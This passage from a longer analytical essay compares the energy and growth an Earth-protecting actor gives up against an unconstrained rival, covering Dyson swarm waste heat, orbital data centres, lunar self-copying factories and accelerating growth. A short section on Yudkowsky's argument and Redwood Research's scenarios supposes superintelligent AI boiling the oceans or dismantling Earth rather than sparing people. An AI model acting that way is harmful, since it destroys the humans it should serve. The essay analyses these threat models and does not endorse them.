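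Matter becomes scarce if an actor wants its computers to be very cold. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to temperature, so a computer at 12 K could in principle do 25 times as much with each joule as one at 300 K. But cold surfaces radiate heat slowly, so they have to be enormous. *Slysh haloes* (2026) gives a figure of about half Jupiter's mass for the film needed to radiate away the whole output of a bright star like the Sun at 12 K, even at 5 grams per square metre. That is about 160 Earth masses, more than all the heavy elements in the planets.

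Even then, Earth's matter would add little. Wright calculates that the rate of computation rises with the fourth root of the mass, so doubling the mass adds about 20%. An unconstrained actor limited to rocky planets, moons and asteroids would almost double its material by using Earth, and could compute 18% faster. If it could also use the giant planets' heavy elements, adding Earth would increase its computing speed by less than half of one percent.

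Earth's matter is worth most to an actor that wants to convert as much rock as possible into machines and has enough sunlight to run them. Such an actor could build nearly twice as much with Earth as without it, if it couldn't mine the giant planets.

### A swarm close to the Sun

Wright finds that an actor with only a little material should put it as close to the Sun as its machines can withstand, because the stronger light there outweighs the efficiency lost from running hot. Both actors would therefore probably begin with a swarm inside Earth's orbit, and the constrained actor would need to avoid blocking Earth's sunlight.

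The gap's share of the swarm would have to be much larger than Earth's share of the sunlight, because light reaches Earth from the whole width of the Sun. At a tenth of Earth's distance from the Sun, a gap that let all of this light through would cover about 0.04% of the swarm, roughly a million times Earth's share. Every free orbit around the Sun crosses Earth's orbital plane, so the collectors couldn't stay out of it, but they could turn edge-on as they passed through the gap. Collectors farther out could catch the light that went through the gap and missed Earth, so the final loss could be very small.

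Waste heat is the larger problem. Wright stresses that a swarm has to radiate away all the energy it collects, except any it sends off in a form such as a radio beam. Suppose a swarm near the Sun collects a share f of the sunlight, uses it, and radiates the heat evenly in all directions. Earth still receives its normal sunlight through the gap, plus infrared heat from the swarm. Full sunlight averages 340 watts per square metre over Earth's surface, so the extra heat is 340f watts per square metre.

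Setting this equal to the 3 °C allowance of 3.6 watts per square metre gives

f = 3.6/340 = 1.1%

This assumes that Earth absorbs all the infrared and that nothing else contributes to the 3 °C of warming. A complete swarm that left a perfect gap for sunlight would add 340 watts per square metre, more than the 240 Earth now absorbs from the Sun, and the oceans would boil away.

Even so, 1% of the Sun's output is about 4 trillion TW, or 200 billion times today's energy use. The two actors could follow the same plan for the first 37 doublings of energy use, and the constrained one would need a different plan only for the last six or seven. Without a better design, the constrained actor would end up with about a hundredth of its rival's energy.

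### Peters's partial swarm

In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, the solar energy researcher Ian Marius Peters (2025) looked for a design for a swarm of solar cells that would leave Earth habitable. He told pv magazine that he started out of curiosity and that a project of this size is, at least today, "absurd and comical". He also meant the paper as a comment on climate change.

Solar cells work poorly close to the Sun because they get too hot. *The Interplanetary Habitable Zone* (2026) reports that commercial panels lose 0.3 to 0.5% of their output for every degree above 25 °C. Peters calculated that a complete sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance would run at about 400 K, or 127 °C, and could convert at most 25% of the light into electricity. At that temperature, an ordinary panel produces a third to a half less than at 25 °C.

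He therefore put his swarm outside Earth's orbit, where it doesn't come between Earth and the Sun. But collectors there catch sunlight that has already passed Earth and radiate some of it back inwards. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports his finding that a complete swarm there would warm Earth by 140 °C.

Peters's compromise is a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, near the inner edge of the asteroid belt. It covers 22% of the sphere at that distance and generates 15.6 trillion TW of electricity, or 4% of the Sun's output. Earth warms by less than 3 °C.

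The swarm needs 1.3 × 10^23 kg of silicon, about 2% of Earth's mass. Dividing that by the area covered gives 0.46 kg per square metre, or a layer 0.2 mm thick. The asteroid belt couldn't supply this much. If Venus is about 15% silicon, as Earth is, the swarm would use nearly a fifth of Venus's silicon. Thinner cells would need proportionally less.

The small amount of warming depends heavily on how little infrared the panels' inner faces emit. If both sides were perfectly black, a simple energy balance suggests that Earth would receive about 37 watts of extra heat per square metre, ten times the amount allowed for 3 °C of warming. To stay within that allowance, the inner faces could emit only about 4% as much infrared as a black surface. Peters's design pairs a grey material on the inside with a black one on the outside. The coatings on some solar water heaters already absorb sunlight well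 while emitting only about 5% as much infrared as a black surface.

A coating would not be enough to protect Earth inside a complete sphere, because trapped heat would bounce between the walls until it was as intense as if the walls were black. The gaps in Peters's swarm let this heat out.

#### Where the other 96% goes

With Peters's swarm, the constrained actor loses 96% of the available energy, but an unconstrained actor with the same cells would also lose most of it. The swarm catches 22% of the sunlight and lets the rest through its gaps. It turns about a fifth of what it catches into electricity and the rest into heat. A complete sphere at the same distance, with cells that worked as well, would generate about 18% of the Sun's output, or 4.5 times as much as the swarm.

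That sphere would take 4.5 times as much silicon, which is more than the rocky planets could supply without using most of the silicon in Venus or Earth. An unconstrained actor might do better to build closer to the Sun with the same amount of silicon as Peters's partial swarm, which has the same area as a complete sphere at Earth's distance. At his 25% limit, the closer sphere would generate six times as much electricity as the partial swarm, though real cells would fall short of the limit.

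By either comparison, the rival's advantage is two or three doublings. This is much less than the 25-fold advantage the 96% figure suggests, but billions of times more than the loss from giving up Earth's sunlight.

### Keeping the heat away from Earth

Designs other than Peters's swarm could recover much of the remaining energy. The constrained actor could shade Earth, send its waste heat in another direction, or put its machines elsewhere.

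A sunshade is the simplest addition. With the one Roger Angel designed, a swarm close to the Sun could collect about 2.3% of the sunlight instead of 1.1%. Much stronger shading would leave less light for plants.

The actor could also aim its waste heat away from Earth. A flat radiator emits most strongly perpendicular to its surface and not at all along its edge. If every radiator in a close-in swarm lay parallel to the plane of Earth's orbit, they would always be almost edge-on to Earth. At a tenth of Earth's distance from the Sun, this would cut the heat reaching Earth by about 90%, so the swarm could collect around 10% of the sunlight. The radiators could no longer share a surface with the collectors, which have to face the Sun. *Slysh haloes* estimates that separating them doubles the mass.

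The collectors and the machines they power don't have to be in the same place. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) describes collectors close to a star that send their power by laser to distant factories. The factories would release their heat far from Earth, and only the energy the collectors lost would heat the inner solar system. The 1% limit would rise to 2% if the collectors lost half the light they caught, and to about 10% if they lost a tenth.

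#### Moving the whole swarm outwards

A complete swarm could capture all the sunlight without overheating Earth if it were far enough from the Sun. The heat inside it falls with the square of its radius, reaching 3.6 watts per square metre at about 19 times Earth's distance from the Sun, near the orbit of Uranus. A swarm that size would have nearly 380 times the area of one at Earth's distance. With panels as heavy as Peters's, it would need eight Earth masses, more than all the rocky planets contain. With film at 5 grams per square metre, it would need less than the mass of Mars. The film could be mostly mirrors that concentrate the faint sunlight onto small solar cells.

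The cold would help an actor that mainly wanted to compute. At Wright's theoretical limit, the same sunlight would support more than four times as much computation there as at Earth's distance. But the swarm would need more material, and a signal would take more than five hours to cross it.

Wright's work also suggests that a complete swarm placed closer in wouldn't have to heat Earth at all. His scheme uses optical circulators, devices that send light along different paths depending on its direction of travel, so that each collector accepts light from the inside and sends its own heat only outwards. He presents this as an "existence proof" that physics allows such a swarm, but gives no design. The loss of efficiency looks modest. A panel that can radiate from only one side runs about 19% hotter in absolute temperature, which is 43 degrees at Peters's distance. That much heating would cut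 the output of ordinary solar cells by 13 to 21%.

#### A screen near Earth

It may be easier to stop the heat just before it reaches Earth. From Earth, a swarm at a tenth of Earth's distance from the Sun would look like a disc around the Sun, about 11 degrees across. A reflective ring between Earth and the Sun could block the heat from this disc and let sunlight through the hole in the middle.

A natural place for the ring is near L1, a point about 1.5 million km from Earth where an object can keep pace with Earth as both orbit the Sun. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) mentions shades near this point that balance gravity against the pressure of sunlight. The ring would need a radius of about 156,000 km, and its outer parts would have to steer constantly to stay in place. A hole wide enough for all of Earth's sunlight would let in less than 3 watts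 of the swarm's heat per square metre of Earth's surface, which is within the 3 °C allowance.

At 5 grams per square metre, the ring would weigh about 380 billion tonnes, roughly what people now mine and harvest in four years. This is a very small job for an actor able to surround the Sun, since the ring's area would be about one part in 36,000 of the swarm's.

If the ring failed while the swarm kept running, Earth would heat up much faster than if Angel's sunshade failed. The top 70 metres of the ocean would warm by about 1 °C a week at first. The constrained actor could switch off its own swarm but not a rival's.

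| Arrangement | Share of sunlight collected with up to 3 °C of warming | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm near the Sun, radiating evenly | 1% | Nothing extra |
| The same, with Angel's sunshade | 2% | Less sunlight on Earth |
| Swarm near the Sun, radiators edge-on to Earth | 10% | About twice the mass |
| Peters's partial swarm | 22% | 1.3 × 10^23 kg of silicon |
| Complete swarm near Uranus's orbit | 100% | 380 times the area of a complete swarm at Earth's distance |
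| Complete swarm near the Sun, with a screen near Earth | Almost 100% | A 380-billion-tonne screen that must not fail |

All the figures except those for Peters's swarm come from simple geometry and ignore the difficulty of building the machines. They suggest that physics doesn't impose a much lower energy limit on the constrained actor. Its main disadvantage would be needing extra material and design work, and whatever time these take.

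### Affording Earth and wanting to keep it

An actor might not spare Earth even if doing so meant giving up very little. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) responds to people who expect superintelligent AI to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Leaving a hole for Earth's sunlight would reduce such an AI's energy income by a fraction of 4.5 × 10^-10. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. He would spend it on something he wanted. Yudkowsky argues that whether an AI spares Earth likewise depends almost entirely on whether it wants to.

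The argument concerns an actor with no interest in Earth, and an unconstrained actor behaves like one. It doesn't show that an actor that wanted to protect Earth would have to give up much to do so. Yudkowsky himself says that 800 gigawatts, a tiny part of the sunlight that reaches Earth, would be enough to keep everyone's body running if something powerful wanted to.

His price is too low for a complete swarm, because it accounts for the hole that lets sunlight reach Earth but not for the swarm's waste heat. If protecting Earth reduced the swarm's output by 1%, the equivalent for Arnault would be $1.7 billion. An indifferent actor wouldn't give up either amount. The difference matters more for an AI that cares slightly about people, which might be willing to give up a billionth of its resources but not a hundredth. Redwood Research lists cases in which AI systems boil the oceans or take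 Earth apart because sparing people would take more resources than they are willing to give up.

Yudkowsky also doubts that people could buy their sunlight. Trade works only if they have something the AI wants and can't get for less elsewhere, and he compares this plan to trying to sell Arnault a cookie for $77. A constrained actor with its own industry in space would be in a much better position to trade. With even 1% of the Sun's output, it would have more than 20 million times the power Earth receives as sunlight, and could offer its rival energy in exchange.

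The constrained actor could also build the screen itself, near Earth. Its rival would then only have to leave the path to the Sun open and not attack the screen. But the screen blocks only heat from the Sun's direction. If the rival built a complete swarm just outside Earth's orbit, heat would come from every direction, and the constrained actor would have to persuade the rival to build elsewhere or stop it by force.

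## Moving industry off Earth

Earth's limits on heat and land stop an actor's growth only while its industry has to stay on Earth. An actor that can build factories on the Moon or in the asteroid belt can keep growing after it reaches those limits, without making Earth uninhabitable. How much an actor gains by ignoring environmental constraints therefore depends partly on how soon it can move industry off Earth, and on whether damaging Earth lets it do so sooner.

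So far, companies are seriously trying to move only one large industry into space, the data centres that run AI.

### Data centres in orbit

On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission approved Starmind, a plan by SpaceX, which also owns xAI, for up to a million satellites carrying AI computers. Each satellite would be 70 to 75 metres long, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* reports that the computers on each would use 175 kilowatts on average. A million satellites would use about three times as much power as all of today's data centres.

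The licence requires SpaceX to launch the first satellite by November 2033 and the last by November 2040. The company hopes to start in the third quarter of 2027, according to Mediasat's *SpaceX Gets Approval to Launch 1 Million Data Center Satellites* (2026). Amazon, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society opposed the application, partly over the risk of collisions and debris, as the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports.

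The hardware now in orbit is tiny by comparison. Google announced on 1 October 2026 that its first Project Suncatcher prototype had reached orbit (Beals, 2026, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*). It carries four AI chips and about one kilowatt of solar panels, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*. Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027. The start-up Starcloud launched a 60 kg satellite with a single Nvidia chip in 2025, and a Chinese group has 12 satellites that have run one of Alibaba's language models.

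SpaceX's plan depends on Starship, a very large rocket whose two stages are meant to fly many times. In November 2026, on its 15th test flight, SpaceX caught the upper stage at the launch site for the first time but lost the booster, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery*. SpaceX had caught boosters three times before, but it has not yet recovered both stages from one flight.

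### What computing in orbit costs

A computer in orbit needs solar panels, radiators and a spacecraft to hold them together. Slava Turyshev of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory estimates in *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) that this takes 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt of computing. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) puts the current launch price at about $1,500 per kilogram, so at 40 kg per kilowatt, launching each kilowatt costs $60,000. The computers cost about $25,600 per kilowatt. These figures roughly agree with an estimate by the consulting firm BCG that orbital data centres would cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as ordinary ones today.

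The main advantage of moving industry off Earth is more sunlight. A satellite that follows the line between day and night is almost always in the sun, so it needs very little battery storage and its panels produce three to five times as much energy as they would at a good site on the ground. Forethought calculates that this makes orbital solar power as cheap as off-grid solar on Earth once launches cost about $250 per kilogram.

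Cooling is harder because there is no air to carry heat away. Ariel Ekblaw, co-founder of Rendezvous Robotics, compared orbiting servers to "little volcanoes" in Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026). Radiators shed more heat when they run hotter. Forethought calculates that a panel sheds 633 watts per square metre at 20 °C and 866 at 40 °C, after subtracting the heat it absorbs from the Sun and Earth.

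The radiators on the International Space Station shed about 13 watts per kilogram, so shedding one kilowatt of heat would take 77 kg of them, which is more than the mass of Turyshev's entire spacecraft. Forethought thinks lighter carbon-fibre panels could shed 175 to 360 watts per kilogram, but nobody has flown such panels on this scale.

The satellites are also hard to repair. Forethought assumes that 9% of the computing power fails each year, or 38% over five years. A technician would replace the dead chips on the ground, but in orbit the panels and radiators that served them go to waste, which raises the cost of launch and of everything except the chips by about 38%.

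| One gigawatt of computing | Cost over five years ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| On Earth, solar with gas backup | 36.8 |
| On Earth, grid power | 37.6 |
| On Earth, off-grid with full battery storage | 42.5 |
| In orbit, launch at $250/kg | 48.2 |
| In orbit, launch at $100/kg | 35.0 |
| In orbit, launch at $50/kg | 30.3 |

The last two rows also assume lighter equipment. On these figures, orbit would be worth more to the constrained actor than to its rival. If the constrained actor refuses to burn gas, staying on Earth costs it 15% more than it costs the rival, although Forethought also used more cautious prices for the option without gas. Moving to orbit would therefore start to save the constrained actor money at a higher launch price, perhaps a little under $200 per kilogram. Google thinks its own system could become feasible at around that price, in about 2035.

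Turyshev sets a harder test, allowing $250 to $1,000 per kilogram for both launching and building the spacecraft, before communications or operations. Forethought puts costs on the ground, excluding computers, at about $12,000 per kilowatt. At 40 kg of spacecraft per kilowatt, that allows $300 per kilogram. If launch took $100 of that, $200 would be left for building the spacecraft. That would be very cheap for a spacecraft, but Forethought prices solar arrays like those on SpaceX's Starlink satellites at about $70 per kilogram.

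Lighter designs would help as much as cheaper rockets. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) outlines a concept for a 16-megawatt satellite that would fit on one Starship, so it would weigh at most about 13 kg per kilowatt. BCG expects orbital data centres to remain uncompetitive on cost, while Forethought thinks they could host much of the new computing capacity built in the 2030s but probably very little before then. These data centres would mostly run trained AI models, because links between satellites are too slow for training large ones.

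Even if these projects succeed, factories on Earth would still make every chip, panel and radiator, and build replacement satellites about every five years. A satellite in low orbit also sends roughly a quarter of its waste heat towards Earth. To grow past Earth's limits, an actor needs factories in space that build more factories from local materials.

### Growing an industry on the Moon

In 1980, a summer study at NASA's Ames Research Center outlined a lunar factory that could copy itself. Its seed, the equipment sent from Earth to start the process, weighed 100 tonnes, including 12 tonnes of paving robots and 4.4 tonnes of mining robots. If the factory and each of its copies made one copy a year, the 100 tonnes would grow to about 100,000 tonnes in ten years.

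The result depends on closure, the share of its own parts that a factory can make. The study found that nearly full closure is far easier to reach than full closure, because making computer chips takes heavy, complicated machinery. But a factory that can't make its last few parts has to import them for every copy of itself.

In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) proposed starting with less, a first shipment of 7.7 tonnes that can't copy itself. People on Earth operate its robots to build a cruder second generation out of poor lunar alloys. Each generation then makes better materials and more of its own electronics, until the sixth makes everything.

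The paper models the build-up in a spreadsheet, with a new generation of machines every two years. Running the machines at full speed takes 41 tonnes of shipments from Earth and ends with up to 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots. Running them at half speed takes only 12 tonnes of shipments, but ends with only 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. The paper estimates that the build-up would take about 20 years. Growing from 7.7 to 40,000 tonnes in that time requires about 12 doublings, or one every 20 months.

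After that, Metzger and colleagues assume that the industry triples every year, doubling in under eight months. At that rate, the lunar industry would go from its fifth-generation energy use of 32 megawatts to today's world energy use in about 12 years. It would also send its own seed to the asteroid belt, with 72 tonnes of equipment in six spacecraft. They wanted industry to move there quickly because the Moon has a limited supply of ice.

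*Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) estimates that developing the equipment and running a crewed lunar outpost would cost less than 30% of the combined civil space budgets of the International Space Station's partner countries.

#### What could slow it down

This plan depends on several optimistic assumptions. The model's 3D printers make 0.5 kg of parts an hour, while commercial printers at the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kg. At the slower speed, each generation could take ten years. If sunlight powers the machines 40% of the time instead of 70%, the industry ends up less than a tenth of the size.

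The robots also have to be able to work without human operators. This is less of an obstacle in a race between automated economies, because both actors would already have such robots on Earth.

Chips are harder to make off Earth. Electronics make up about 390 kg, or 5%, of the first shipment. If 5% of later equipment also had to come from Earth, 40,000 tonnes of equipment would require 2,000 tonnes of imports, and an industry a thousand times larger would require 2 million tonnes. Metzger and colleagues found that even chips alone would become too expensive to launch within a few decades, so their plan requires chip factories on the Moon by the fifth generation. They call their assessment very rough and leave out the cost of developing the technology.

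### Taking Mercury apart

The most ambitious proposal is to dismantle Mercury and build a Dyson swarm from it, which Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg describe in *Eternity in six hours* (2013). Solar collectors made from the first rock mined would power further mining, so the swarm would grow exponentially. A comment on Forethought's newsletter gives the build time as three decades.

The energy needed to lift the rock is not the main difficulty. Sunlight at Mercury is nearly seven times as strong as at Earth. A panel as heavy as those in Peters's design that converted a tenth of this light into electricity would generate enough energy to lift its own mass off the planet in about an hour and a quarter. If the launch system wasted 90% of the energy, it would still take only 13 hours.

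The result depends on the assumption that the factories can keep doubling. Growing from 100 tonnes to the mass of Mercury takes about 62 doublings, so finishing in 30 years means doubling every six months on average. The size of the seed makes little difference. Starting with a million tonnes removes only 13 doublings, and the factories would still have to double every seven or eight months.

| Doubling time | 100 tonnes grows to match today's world energy use | 100 tonnes grows to the mass of Mercury |
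|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25 years | 62 years |
| 6 months | 12 years | 31 years |
| 16 days | 13 months | 2.7 years |

The middle column assumes that space industry uses about 8 kilowatts of power per tonne, the same as Metzger's first shipment. The 16-day row uses Binder's limit for a future solar energy system on Earth, and there is no evidence that a whole industry could match it in space.

Damaging Earth can only help an actor send its seed earlier or make it larger. It would not speed up any of these doublings, so once the seed has left, a constrained actor's factories can grow as fast as its rival's, at least until the swarm is big enough to heat Earth.

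### How much a habitable Earth can launch

Metzger and colleagues estimate that landing one kilogram on the Moon means launching about four into low Earth orbit. If a Starship carries 150 tonnes to orbit, landing NASA's 100-tonne seed would take three flights. Forethought reports that US aviation regulators currently allow up to 145 Starship launches a year, while its fast scenario for orbital computing requires more than 10,000.

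| Seed landed on the Moon | Starship flights | Time at 145 flights a year | Time at 10,000 flights a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tonnes | 3 | 1 week | 3 hours |
| 10,000 tonnes | 270 | 2 years | 10 days |
| 1 million tonnes | 27,000 | 180 years | 2.7 years |
| 100 million tonnes | 2.7 million | 18,000 years | 270 years |

Launching the equipment takes little energy. Each flight burns about 4,500 tonnes of propellant, a little over a fifth of it methane. The methane for three flights contains as much energy as the world uses in seven seconds. Launching a million-tonne seed would take as much as the world uses in about 18 hours, and the rockets would emit roughly 70 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, less than 0.2% of annual human emissions.

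Clean fuel wouldn't cost much either. Forethought estimates that the propellant for one flight costs about $900,000, or $6 per kilogram of cargo. If a constrained actor used methane made with solar power, and paid three times as much for both the methane and the oxygen, each kilogram would cost another $12 to launch.

Soot and re-entry pollution may set a tighter limit. Forethought considers rocket soot negligible at current launch rates but possibly significant at thousands of Starship flights a year, although Starship's methane fuel burns more cleanly than most rocket fuels. It also estimates that old satellites from 100 gigawatts of orbital data centres would release 30 to 70 times as much aluminium oxide when they burned up as those from today's planned satellite networks. Some research suggests that this could damage the ozone layer.

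Factory equipment sent to the Moon doesn't come back, so it avoids most of the re-entry problem. Keeping all of Starmind running would be much dirtier. At 40 kg per kilowatt it would weigh 7 million tonnes, and replacing it every five years would take about 9,300 flights a year.

An unconstrained actor could ignore all of this and might use rockets that nobody else would tolerate. Project Orion, a US programme of the 1950s and 1960s, designed spacecraft propelled by nuclear explosions. If an actor lands R times as much equipment as its rival, and both industries double every d years, its head start is

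d × log2(R)

An actor that lands 100 times as much mass as a rival starts 6.6 doublings ahead. That is a lead of 3.3 years if industry in space doubles every six months, or three and a half months if it doubles every 16 days.

### If a small seed is enough

If 100 or even 10,000 tonnes of equipment can start a self-expanding industry, both actors can leave Earth almost at once. The constrained actor could stay within today's launch cap and still land about 5,400 tonnes on the Moon each year, 700 times Metzger's first shipment. This capacity is the best reason to take the small-seed view seriously. Metzger and colleagues started with crude machines because launches were expensive, but an actor with Starship could send better machines and plenty of spares.

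Timing would still matter. If industry in space doubled every six months, an actor that landed the same seed a month after its rival would have 11% less industry. With a 16-day doubling time, it would have 73% less.

A small seed also takes a long time to relieve the pressure on Earth. If industry on Earth and on the Moon both doubled every year, Earth would reach the constrained actor's heat ceiling in six and a half years, when a 100-tonne seed would have grown to only about 9,000 tonnes. Even after landing 375,000 tonnes, a year's cargo at 10,000 flights, industry in space would need 19 more doublings to use as much power as Earth's ceiling allows, which would take almost ten years at one doubling every six months. Until then, most of the constrained actor's industry would remain on Earth, and its rival could keep growing there. Starting the lunar industry long before Earth reached the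 ceiling would help more than rushing to launch cargo at the last minute.

### If space needs a large Earth economy

Nobody has built a factory that can copy itself from raw materials, even on Earth, where air, water and spare parts are easy to get. A lunar seed would have to replace, import or do without the products of almost all the 398 industries in Binder's tables. The real seed could therefore weigh a million tonnes or more, or an actor might first need a much larger economy on Earth to develop the technology and supply the missing parts.

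Growth on Earth would then determine who left first. If expansion into space requires an economy ten times today's size, the fossil economy reaches that size in 2.9 years at Binder's growth rates for automated economies, and the one using solar power and batteries reaches it in 5.1. If oil and gas become five times as costly after the first fourfold expansion, the fossil economy takes 3.3 years, and its head start shrinks from 2.2 years to 1.8. With industry in space doubling every six months, even a 1.8-year head start would make the fossil economy's space industry about 12 times as large as its rival's.

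If the requirement were 50 times today's economy, the head start would lengthen to between 2.6 and 3.7 years. If it were more than about 90 times today's energy use, the constrained actor would reach its heat ceiling before meeting the requirement, and would have to reflect sunlight away from Earth or find a way to start smaller.

In a plausible middle case, lunar factories make heavy things like metal frames and solar panels but import their electronics. If electronics stayed at 5% of the mass, 10,000 flights a year could support 7.5 million tonnes of new equipment annually. At 8 kilowatts per tonne, that would add only about 60 gigawatts of industry a year. Growth would no longer be exponential, and an actor willing to launch ten times as much could add industry ten times as fast for as long as it needed the imports.

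If chips were the only part that had to come from Earth, and they made up a thousandth of the mass, the same flights could support about 3 terawatts of new industry a year. Chip production might then limit both actors before launch capacity did.

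## When a faster grower outgrows everyone else

A head start of a year or two in reaching space might be temporary, or it might decide who controls the solar system. An actor could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate the world, without using force. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson sets aside the possibility that other countries would go to war to prevent this and considers whether the country that leads in AI could grow until everyone else's output was negligible. He tentatively concludes that it probably could, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

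Davidson was thinking of a lead in AI. A lead from ignoring environmental damage is different because rivals already know how to get it and choose not to.

### Growth that speeds up

Two economies that grow exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative size. Davidson thinks advanced AI could break this pattern. Output could then pay for more labour, in the form of robots and AI systems, which would produce more output. Together with improving technology, this would make the growth rate itself rise. He illustrates it with the curve

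Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is an economy's starting output and k sets how strongly its size speeds up its growth. At any moment the economy grows at the rate kY, so when it doubles in size its growth rate doubles too. The larger of two economies therefore pulls away from the smaller one, even if they have the same k.

If taken literally, the curve reaches infinite output at t = 1/(kY0). In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek call this a Type II growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date. Physical limits would end either kind, so the curve can only describe the years before those limits matter.

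Suppose two actors start at the same size, and care for the environment lowers the constrained actor's k by 10%. Set both starting outputs to 1. The unconstrained actor has grown M-fold when kt = 1 − 1/M. Putting that time into the constrained actor's curve, with 0.9k in place of k, gives it an output of 1/(0.1 + 0.9/M). The unconstrained actor's lead is therefore

M × (0.1 + 0.9/M) = 0.9 + 0.1M

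| Growth of the unconstrained actor | Its lead if growth is exponential and care slows it by 10% | Its lead if growth accelerates and care lowers k by 10% | Constrained actor's share with accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.07 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 48% |
| 10-fold | 1.26 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 | 34% |
| 100-fold | 1.6 to 1 | 11 to 1 | 8% |
| 1,000-fold | 2 to 1 | 101 to 1 | 1% |

The same lead looks small when measured in time. Lowering k by 10% multiplies the time the constrained actor needs to reach any given size by 1/0.9, an increase of only 11%. If the unconstrained actor starts by growing at 30% a year, it reaches 100 times its original size after 3.3 years, and the constrained one gets there 4.4 months later. If neither could grow any larger than that, the constrained actor would close the 11-to-1 gap in those 4.4 months, unless the leader had used its advantage first.

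Accelerating growth also makes starting size more valuable. Because the growth rate is kY, a constrained actor whose k is 10% lower can match an unconstrained actor's growth rate by starting 11% larger, and it then stays 11% larger as long as growth follows this curve. If growth were exponential, the unconstrained actor would eventually overtake it despite the head start.

Growth may never accelerate like this. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that weak links, the essential tasks that are slow to improve, would restrain a growth explosion, although they call their numbers very preliminary. Binder's automated economies also grow at a constant rate. In either case the exponential column is the better guide, and a 10% penalty does much less harm.

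### Trade and self-sufficiency

Davidson raises four objections to his own argument, beginning with trade. Countries that trade extensively behave like one larger economy, so when growth accelerates, the largest trading bloc pulls ahead, whatever the size of its individual members. The United States has about 25% of world output and couldn't outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries traded with one another. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

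Davidson thinks the United States could reach that level through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. He must be multiplying the ratio of US output to everyone else's by eight, since a 25% share can't rise eightfold. The United States and its allies together already have more than half of world output.

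An environmental penalty on everyone else lowers this threshold for an unconstrained actor. If environmental care reduces everyone else's k by 10%, the unconstrained actor can outgrow them from a starting share of 47%. If the penalty is 43%, which is how much giving up fossil fuels slows Binder's automated economy, a share of 36% is enough. A small country or a single company would still have far too small a share.

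Trade also spreads the benefits of pollution. If constrained countries buy cheap steel that an unconstrained country makes with coal, they share some of its advantage, but they also fund the environmental damage they are trying to prevent. This gives them a reason to stop trading that an ordinary technological leader's customers don't have.

The second objection is that no country is self-sufficient. Chipmaking depends on firms in many countries, and the United States would have to repeat years of ASML's work on lithography before it could make advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still be ahead. It could use its lead to negotiate better terms, or it could separate its economy gradually. Davidson isn't convinced by the objection, because an economy that doubles every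 year or every week would soon recover.

It is more convincing against a small unconstrained actor. A large bloc can replace most of what it used to buy from a small rival, while the small rival loses access to nearly everything. Being allowed to pollute makes power and metal cheaper but does little to help an actor build a lithography machine. If an embargo cut the unconstrained actor's output to a third and left its rivals unharmed, the actor would need 3.2 years to make up the loss, even with the 34-point growth gap between Binder's fossil and solar economies.

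### An edge that needs no secret

Davidson finds the third objection, technological diffusion, the most troubling. Copying is usually easier than inventing, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for decades. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph that Davidson thinks made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also buy a robot and take it apart.

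Davidson expects the leader's own companies to spread its technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to sell their systems abroad. An American AI might direct German workers building robots in a German factory, and those robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block profitable sales and accept lower output in the short run. Davidson thinks the government might do so after a coup by a small group, or as part of an alliance against authoritarian countries. Export controls on AI chips are already a step in that direction.

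This objection has little force against an actor whose edge comes from ignoring environmental constraints. Everybody already knows how to burn coal and dump waste in a river, so the leader has no secret to guard and no sales to block. It therefore doesn't have to meet Davidson's main condition for outgrowing the world.

Copying still erodes the rest of the faster grower's lead. Its rivals can copy its better robots and mining machines, and it can copy their better solar panels. After enough copying, the only remaining difference is between the fastest clean method and the fastest dirty one, whoever invented them.

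The constrained actor can also relax its constraints. If it were about to lose a war, it could burn coal for a year and accept some of the damage it had been trying to avoid. A rival that expected this would know that it could lose part of its lead as soon as it became threatening. This option becomes less attractive as the planet gets closer to serious harm, because each further year of burning does more damage.

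The fourth objection is that forming a bloc sets a precedent for splitting it. If 100 people have equal shares of the economy, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson's best answers are that a shared ideology can hold a bloc together, and that a government can stop part of its own country from breaking away.

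This objection would apply little to a single AI system or a tightly controlled state. It applies more to an alliance of several unconstrained actors, because a common dislike of environmental limits gives its members no reason to trust one another. Countries that want to keep Earth habitable share a purpose. If they exclude an actor for damaging the planet, members who obey the rules have less reason to worry that they will be excluded next.

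### Claiming the solar system

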